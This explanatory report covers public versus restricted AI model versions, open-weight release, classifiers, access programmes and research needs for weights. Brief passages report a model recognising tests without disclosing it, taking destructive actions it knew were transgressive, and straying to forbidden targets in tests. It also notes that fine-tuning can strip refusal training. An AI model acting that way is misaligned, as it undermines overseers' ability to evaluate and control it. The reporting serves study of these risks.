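# The costs of keeping separate public and restricted versions of an AI model

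## What does it mean to keep a public and a restricted version of a model?

Some AI developers offer one model in two versions. Anyone may use the public version, which lacks certain capabilities or has filters that block them. The restricted version has those capabilities, and only users whom the developer has checked and approved through a "trusted access programme" may use it. The capabilities are mostly dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful work. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who repair them and criminals who exploit them. During 2026, two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), adopted the practice for cybersecurity, and Anthropic extended it to biology. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) named three of the practice's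 costs.

### Weights and who holds them

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, inspect its inner workings and train it further to change its behaviour.

Most people use a model through a hosted service. The weights stay on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers through a website or a programming interface (API). The operator can therefore check each request, refuse it, keep a record of it, or cut the customer off.

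In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, with or without the code and training data. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* describes open-weight models as those that anyone can download and run locally, without going through a company's API. Once the weights are published, the developer has no practical way to check what people do with the model.

Self-hosting means that an organisation runs a model on machines it controls, such as a hospital's own servers. This requires a copy of the weights, and an open-weight release is the simplest way to get one. A developer could also give the weights to a single customer under contract without publishing them, so a model that is closed to the public can in principle still run on a customer's premises.

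### Different weights

A developer can separate the two versions by giving them different weights. It can filter the public model's training data, leaving out material on a subject so that the model never learns it, or it can train a finished model further until a particular ability no longer shows. Neither method depends on a filter running on the developer's servers, so the developer can publish the public weights without releasing the restricted ones. To have a restricted version as well, the developer must also train or keep back a counterpart that has the missing ability.

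El Feghali and colleagues object that suppressing capabilities before release leaves a model open to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around its restrictions, and denies those capabilities to all users because of the risk from a few. The jailbreak objection is stronger against removing knowledge after training, which may leave traces in the weights, than against filtering the training data, since a filtered model was not trained on the material.

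### One set of weights, different safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights, so they differ in the systems around those weights.

Fable 5 runs with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and stop dangerous requests or answers. The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second language model. The system then uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing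 one.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, it automatically falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable model. The user sees a notice when this happens. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API receives a refusal with a stated reason by default, but its developer can opt in to the fallback.

The public version's performance therefore depends on the subject. At launch Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. On blocked subjects the user gets Opus 4.8, which can perform far worse than Mythos 5. In a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that Fable's safeguards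 flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

Because the versions differ in their settings, one set of weights can yield more than two of them. The first Mythos 5 users got the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned the reverse for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

Anthropic has replaced the pair twice and kept the design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes the two as configurations of one model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes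 them as configurations of one model and lists the same price for both. The fallback model now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so public users lose very little on that kind of work.

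### A fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. A developer that fine-tunes a copy of its public model gets a second set of weights that is close to the first but produces different behaviour.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a restricted version of GPT-5.4, on 14 April 2026. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), it refuses legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4 and has added abilities, including analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered it only to customers in the highest tiers of its trusted access programme, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

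A developer can offer a restricted version of a model by switching off the public model's filters or by training a separate copy, and by August 2026 OpenAI was doing both. The Blue tier of its Daybreak programme offered the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level guardrails, while the Red tier offered the separately trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each model completed requests for advanced techniques such as chaining exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its guardrails on and 2.0% under Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the guardrails made almost no difference to these requests because the general model itself still refused them, which is a reason to train a separate one.

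That test is OpenAI's own, and it counts responses to the most sensitive kinds of request, regardless of their quality. The restricted copy differs from the public model more clearly in how rarely it refuses than in what it can do. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark (ExploitGym), but did worse on an evaluation of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports.

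Mythos 5 produced its Firefox exploits with the safeguards off, using the same weights that the public uses, so Anthropic must rely mainly on the classifiers for tasks of that kind. OpenAI, by contrast, puts part of the restriction into the weights. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its current general model, OpenAI reported training it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and planned to limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

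GPT-5.4-Cyber has had three successors. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) records that GPT-5.5-Cyber entered limited preview on 7 May. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and the current model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The extra training therefore adds a restraint as well as removing some. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported results from a test that surrounds the assigned target with easy but forbidden ones. Without safety instructions, the new model strayed from its assigned target in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor. Irregular, an AI security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long multistep tasks. OpenAI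 first gave access to a select group of approved Red customers.

### The three costs

El Feghali and colleagues, at the Canadian research institute Mila, McGill University and the software company ServiceNow, describe existing practice as using separate deployments. The public receives a model with the sensitive capabilities removed or suppressed, while privileged users get access through closed APIs or internal systems. They say this separation limits open-weight release for scientific purposes, prevents organisations from self-hosting models where privacy matters, and adds the overhead of serving several model variants or auxiliary components, such as classifiers.

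The paper makes this claim in one sentence of its introduction. It cites earlier work for each cost but measures none of them. Its experiments concern the proposed remedy, a single released model with some capabilities locked behind a key. The claim also treats quite different arrangements as one practice, although the costs that can arise depend on how the developer separates the versions.

| Way of separating | Limits open-weight release | Prevents self-hosting | Adds serving overhead |
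|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights (filtering or removal) | For the restricted version only | For the restricted version only | Yes: two models to run |
| Same weights, different classifiers | For both versions, since publishing one publishes the other | For both versions, unless something stops the user from switching the classifiers off | Classifiers and a fallback model, but no second copy of the main model's weights |
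| Fine-tuned copy | For the restricted copy; the public weights could go out, but others could then try similar fine-tuning | As for open release | Yes: two models to run, though they may share most of their weights |

### Costs of two versions and costs of closed weights

A closed public version cannot be self-hosted either, which complicates the first two costs on the list. If a cost would remain after the developer merged the two versions and changed nothing else, then having two versions did not cause it.

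Closed weights prevent customers from running a model on their own machines, whether the model is public or restricted. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines, for example, cannot install Fable 5.2, because Anthropic offers it only as a hosted service, through its own apps, its developer platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic gave every customer Mythos 5.2 on the same terms, the hospital would gain some capabilities but still have no weights to install. The same is true of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as an API model that customers cannot fine-tune, and the public GPT-5.6 Sol is not available for download either.

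The method of separation can also give a developer a reason to keep its weights closed. Anyone who downloaded Fable 5 could run it without the classifiers and would then have Mythos 5. In its risk assessment, Anthropic names theft of the weights as a way for a well-resourced state to gain the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. As long as those capabilities need restricting, a developer that separates versions by classifier alone cannot release the weights of the public version.

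Even with a single version, the developer might not have released the weights. A company that feared the same misuse and had only one model would keep that model closed too. Anthropic did so in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which went to a limited group of partners and had no public counterpart. Anthropic's classifier against distillation is further evidence, since a company that works to stop rivals from copying its model through the answers is unlikely to give away the weights. Lost open release is a cost of separation only if the developer would otherwise have published the weights.

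Keeping separate versions has a clearer drawback when the public model's weights are open. Suppose a developer publishes a filtered model and keeps the full one on its own servers. A researcher can study the published model in detail but cannot examine the withheld capability as closely, and a security team on an isolated network can install the public version but cannot reach the restricted one. For both, this arrangement is worse than if the developer had published the full model but better than if it had published nothing.

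The third cost, the higher expense of serving, comes more directly from keeping two versions, because a developer that merged them would no longer have to run two models. The classifiers are an exception, because Anthropic would still have to screen the public's requests if it withdrew Mythos and kept only Fable.

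## Why not give everyone the full version?

A developer would avoid most of these costs by keeping a single version and publishing its weights. The argument against this is that some capabilities help attackers as well as defenders, that a developer often cannot tell from a request which of them is asking, and that the developer cannot recall or supervise weights after publishing them.

### Reading intent from a request

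A vaccine researcher and someone trying to alter a virus to escape the immune system may both ask which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this example to argue that a safety system cannot judge such requests by their content alone. If the system refuses the question to avoid helping an attacker, it also fails the researcher. Users can add context, such as saying they work in a laboratory, but an attacker can make that up. Attackers can also split a task that the model would refuse into ordinary questions that it will answer.

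Wybitul therefore proposes checking the user as well as the request. The provider would sort sensitive material into categories with experts' help, and set a form of verification for each. When the model's answer falls into a sensitive category, the system would check whether the user has the required credential. In Wybitul's example, basic biology requires no check, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require proof of identity, and answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted access programmes follow the same principle, but they approve users for a broad field such as cybersecurity rather than for narrow topics.

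Wybitul has not built or tested the proposed design. Verification gives legitimate users a new option if the provider requires it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, but inconveniences them if it is also required for questions that anyone can now ask. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. That is an average over all users, though, and a microbiologist could run into the check all day. Wybitul also concedes that some countries lack the relevant certificates, and that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

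### Weights cannot be recalled

Checks of this kind work only while users reach the model through the provider. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open models. A developer can ask hosting sites to take the file down, but it cannot revoke copies people already have or stop them from sharing those copies.

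If everyone has the full version, licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

Safeguards inside the weights are also fragile. A few steps of fine-tuning can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). One skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, conclude that a developer should judge an open model by the most dangerous version others could make of it. A capability that is tolerable in a hosted service may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

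A developer can openly release a closed model later but can't undo an open release, so it has a reason to wait if it is unsure about the risk. This argument is weaker for very large models, since fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Giving defenders the capability first

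If a developer withheld a capability from everyone, the people who protect computer systems would not have it either. Attackers might still steal the model, build their own or use an open model that is slightly behind. To avoid this outcome, a developer can use differential access, choosing who gets a capability and when so that defenders have the advantage.

How far the developer restricts access depends on how dangerous the capability is and which defender would use it. The developer can release low-risk capabilities widely, including by publishing weights. It vets and monitors users of riskier ones, and it reserves the most dangerous, such as offensive abilities that match a state's, for a handful of organisations. Among defenders, it favours those that can keep the tool secure and whose work protects many others. For example, a developer whose model finds complex software flaws might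 first offer it to the maintainers of widely used open-source libraries, because one repair there protects everyone who uses the library.

Limiting the full version to vetted organisations leaves out many of those that need help most. A school or small hospital may be a frequent target of ransomware but lack the staff to pass the vetting or use the tool. It benefits only indirectly, when its software suppliers fix flaws and it installs the updates.

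### The marginal-risk test

Opponents of restriction reply that attackers already have many tools, and that a developer should count only the harm that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a test with six steps. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from open models, compared with older technology, closed models or another stated baseline. One of their two worked examples is the automated search for software flaws:

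1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states could use an open model to find flaws that they then exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. They also have a natural advantage, as they need one usable flaw while defenders must deal with all of them.
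3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this work with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a provider that sees every request must still separate legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones.
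5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Language models can strengthen defence too, and researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not tip the balance sharply towards attack.

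On this basis they judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low. But in their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk because open image models let non-experts make such pictures on a phone or laptop, users can easily get around the guardrails, and good defences are hard to find. They also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

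The answer to the fourth step is now out of date. A report of 29 October 2026, listed on the research organisation Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. This is evidence of what the model can do, not of attacks by criminals, so the later steps of the test still matter. The sixth matters most here because the verdict of low risk depended on defenders having better tools than attackers, and a restricted version is one way to ensure that.

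Kapoor and colleagues say their test cannot settle a release decision on its own. It has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, it leaves out what is lost by not releasing, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of. Tse and colleagues, who also use marginal risk, add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. If the baseline includes the previous open model, the baseline rises with each release.

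### How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

If open models soon match the restricted one, restricting it only delays public access to those capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay using scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the public release of the open model's weights.

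Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier flagship releases were in the same range. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. On these figures, the gap has not steadily closed, but it has remained a matter of months.

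Other measures broadly agree. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, however. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

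None of these figures directly measures how scarce a restricted capability is. Raschka compares open models with closed models that anyone can use, so the comparison leaves out restricted versions. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos 5 could write browser exploits that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a general score for Fable is a poor guide to when open models will match Mythos at that task. The GLM-5.3 result came less than five months after Mythos 5 launched, which fits a delay of months, but the two tests differed.

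A head start of a few months may be enough in cybersecurity if defenders use it to find and fix flaws and users then install the fixes. The same head start would probably help less in biology, because vaccines and the screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place than a software patch.

The delay also depends on other companies, because withholding a capability achieves little if a competitor publishes it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, was free to download. They acknowledge that those benchmarks were not the same as Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures.

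### Government positions

In the United States, official policy has so far favoured open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025.

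An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models. Eight days later the White House was instead preparing to include open models once they reached frontier capability, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which cited WIRED. A Chinese summary of the same story, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), put the threshold at the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared that businesses would avoid open models that lacked government approval, but also that tests of up to 30 days would hold back development.

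The scheme is hard to describe further because the White House had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Amazon Ergo now matches Fable 5 on the general index, so an American open model may already be near the threshold, depending on how officials measure it.

The US government has not banned open models. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and described narrower measures such as limits on public procurement. The industry continues to lobby. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance cited lower costs among the benefits of open weights, as Dille (2026)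 reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, but the accompanying voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to take core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards.

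### Release in stages

Developers have several options between publishing the full model and keeping it on their own servers. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers open models in proportion to their demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't download the weights.

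Controlled downloads would preserve much of the research value of open weights, but each copy could leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

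Tse and colleagues recommend a similar scheme with three zones. A developer publishes the weights of a green-zone model, releases a yellow-zone model in stages or to selected users, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. Their example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the security partners time to prepare, but scientists and organisations that wanted to host the model themselves had to wait. Staging did not remove the dangerous ability, since GLM-5.3 later turned security fixes into exploits.

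## What can researchers do with released weights that a hosted service does not allow?

Researchers can send requests to a hosted model and study its answers. If they have the weights, they can also read the probabilities behind each answer, retrain the model however they like, observe and change its internal calculations, and keep the same copy for as long as they need it. Neither arrangement gives them the training data.

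Kapoor and colleagues argue that weights are essential for several kinds of research on AI security, safety and interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers). They also expect open weights to let more people take part in research and to make results easier to reproduce. Their position paper calls for research to test these benefits and does not measure them itself. El Feghali and colleagues cite it when they say that separate versions limit open release for science.

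How much a scientist loses without the weights depends on the research question. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish four main ways of using a model: sampling its answers, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Some questions also require the model's output probabilities, or its training data and earlier copies.

### Answers and probabilities

Sampling is enough to show that a model can do something, or to get a solution that researchers can check. For example, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) tested whether a language model can write another neural network's weights without running any code. The researchers sent the same messages to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 through the companies' public APIs, gave the models no tools, and ran every simulation themselves. The resulting weights steered a real tractor. The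 researchers could test the controller itself, so they did not need to know how the language models had produced it.

A hosted service can limit even sampling, because its filters may block the answers a researcher wants to study. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Its researchers used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech.

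Other questions require the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. Many hosted services return only the text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis. Anyone relying on a model's diagnosis needs to know how confident the model is, and most methods of estimating confidence use the probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it calculated.

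Researchers who can't see a closed model's probabilities may still be able to estimate its confidence well enough for some purposes by prompting it and comparing repeated answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes an earlier study that did this. The models tended to be overconfident, but the method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to a model. A developer could also remove most of this obstacle by returning the probabilities through its API.

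### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers test whether a model's safety training survives further training. In one of the studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API, and the open-weight Llama 2. Fine-tuning on a handful of deliberately harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its safety training.

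OpenAI's API was enough for this study because the data fitted within its size limit and the researchers needed only the model's answers. They could not have used it to test a new fine-tuning method. As of June 2025, the API offered eight models and three training methods, accepted up to 512 megabytes of data by default, and let users adjust only a few settings. During training, users could see overall measures of error and accuracy but not what was changing inside the model. By contrast, researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton used two open models to develop a simpler way to train a model on human preferences, and found that it outperformed existing methods.

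A developer can also prohibit fine-tuning of a particular model. OpenAI does not allow it for GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, so outside researchers cannot test how well this restricted version's remaining refusals would hold up under further training.

### Activations and weights

While a model processes text, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers who can read them may detect things the model's answers do not reveal, such as whether it recognises that it is being tested.

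Before Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's researchers monitored its activations and found signs that it often recognised tests and grading without mentioning them in its written reasoning. They also found signs that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it recognised those actions as transgressive. The researchers then used steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs, to suppress its awareness of being graded. This changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

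The researchers could not have answered the same question by sampling, because they were looking for what the model did not write. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on Mythos 5 because Anthropic has not released the weights. They can study the same phenomenon in open models, which are only a few months behind on general measures, but findings about another model would not show whether Anthropic's description of its own model is right.

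By altering the weights, researchers can test which parts of a model cause a behaviour. In another study in Miller and colleagues' review, a team in Singapore examined the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models and identified several that were critical to safety. After the team edited those layers, the models resisted jailbreaks and still performed well on harmless requests. A hosted service that offered only fine-tuning would not have let the team choose which layers to edit.

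Developing a new kind of model may require even more control. El Feghali and colleagues proposed replacing the separate versions with a single model, which had to keep working after they moved some of its weights to other positions. They found that moving weights in an ordinary trained model destroyed what it had learned, so they trained two models from scratch, with 180 million and 650 million weights.

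Researchers can also use released weights to try to make models cheaper to run. NVIDIA researchers reduced a 12-billion-weight Mistral model to 8 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to 4 billion by removing parts of each. The reduced Mistral model beat others of its size on common language benchmarks, and NVIDIA published its weights.

### Training data and checkpoints

Few open-weight releases include the training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without it, researchers cannot tell whether a model has reproduced a bias in the data or amplified it. Researchers also cannot easily check whether benchmark questions appeared in the data, which would inflate the model's score.

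To find out when a behaviour appeared, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. Anthropic used checkpoints to study Mythos 5's awareness of being graded and found that it increased during training. Someone with only the final weights could detect this awareness but not how it had changed.

Few developers publish their pretraining data and checkpoints. Miller and colleagues studied eight open model families, none of which came with open pretraining data. They name BLOOM and OLMo as exceptions among other open models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) therefore distinguishes between models with open weights and models that are fully open source. If Anthropic merged Fable and Mythos and published only the weights, researchers still could not do work that requires the pretraining data and checkpoints.

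### Reproducing a result

A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it without renaming it, or withdraw it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

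In a more recent example, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to exclude foreign nationals but could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When they returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A researcher who tested Fable 5's coding on 10 June and again in July would have tested two different systems, even if the weights were identical.

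This example involves a second difficulty, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. A hosted product combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes other models, so researchers cannot be sure which part produced a result. On ExploitBench, for example, a score for Fable 5 with fallback switched on would mostly measure Opus 4.8, because the classifiers flagged nearly every episode. Researchers could use the fallback notices to count Opus 4.8's answers separately.

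Michaelov and colleagues use these problems, along with the lack of access to probabilities and internals, to judge what each kind of model can establish:

| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| That a model can do something at all | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| A solution that others can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| How well a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Sufficient |
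| Which of two models performs better | Only if the versions stay fixed and the model's own contribution is known | Sufficient |
| Why a model behaves as it does, from its outputs | Only if those conditions hold and enough information is available | Sufficient |
| Why a model behaves as it does, from its internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes, as data or training code may also be needed |

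A developer could meet several of these conditions without releasing weights. It could let researchers select an exact version, promise to keep it available for a reasonable period, and offer the model without the surrounding components. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that provided the necessary version controls and assurances.

In the meantime, researchers can keep good records. The tractor study reports the model names, settings and date of its sessions, and its researchers saved every request and response. Readers can still check what happened on 7 November 2026, even though Anthropic launched a successor to Fable 5.1 two days later.

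Even with open weights, researchers may not get identical results. Differences in hardware, software and numerical precision can change a model's output, and a developer can take down the published weights. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report their set-up and, where possible, store their own copy of the model.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 also had limits that users could not see. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Anthropic had made the model less effective on requests related to frontier AI development, such as those about pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up other companies' development of powerful AI without comparable safeguards.

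The cybersecurity and biology filters fell back to another model, but under these limits Fable itself would continue to answer, less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations, and applying a small set of extra weights. It had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but users would not know when it affected their own requests. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

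Many AI researchers objected to Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from supporters of open models and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote that the policy painted Anthropic "clearly as anti-science". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, distinguished the hidden limits from the visible filters, which it described as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Critics also feared that the policy would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

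Anthropic apologised on 10 June and reversed its decision to hide the limits. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had chosen hidden limits so that it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. The company updated the system card on 11 June and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

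The hidden limits lasted only days and affected few requests, so they probably distorted little research. The risk was greatest for studies of AI development. The limits would have affected most requests from a team measuring how well Fable 5 could build a training pipeline, and the team could have published a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it. The visible fallback prevents that mistake, but the team still cannot measure what Fable can do on those tasks. With the weights, the team could run the model without any limits that Anthropic applies on its servers.

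### How much research depends on open weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how researchers use open and closed models. They reviewed the most cited papers that named any of eight open model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, in the title or abstract. Of 516 separate papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. Those 242 papers produced 258 entries because some covered several model families.

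Fine-tuning appeared in 67% of the entries. Examining a model's internals and compressing a model each appeared in 27%, and other modifications in 16%. Continued pretraining, which extends a model's general knowledge with large amounts of text, and combining models each appeared in about 8%. Tests of how models run on different hardware made up about 1%.

For comparison, the team found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them prompted the models, and none fine-tuned them. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's older models through its API.

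These counts show that researchers do much more with open models than with closed ones, but not how much research would disappear without open weights. The team left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 258 entries cannot be used to calculate what share of all research with open models needs the weights. The selection also favours papers that name a model in the title or abstract, and it covers only work published between 2019 and 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their current pairs of models.

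Whether a study requires weights can also depend on what companies offer at the time. Miller and colleagues classified studies as requiring weights if they used direct preference optimization, a method of training a model on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI has since added that method to its API, so some of this work might now be possible on a closed model.

Researchers may also prefer open models for reasons unrelated to inspecting or changing them. Most of the open models in the review had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights and could run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. A university that already owns suitable machines can run such a model without paying for each request. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* advises researchers to start with small, open models. A count of papers that used open models therefore cannot show whether researchers chose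 them for these advantages or because they needed to inspect or change the weights.

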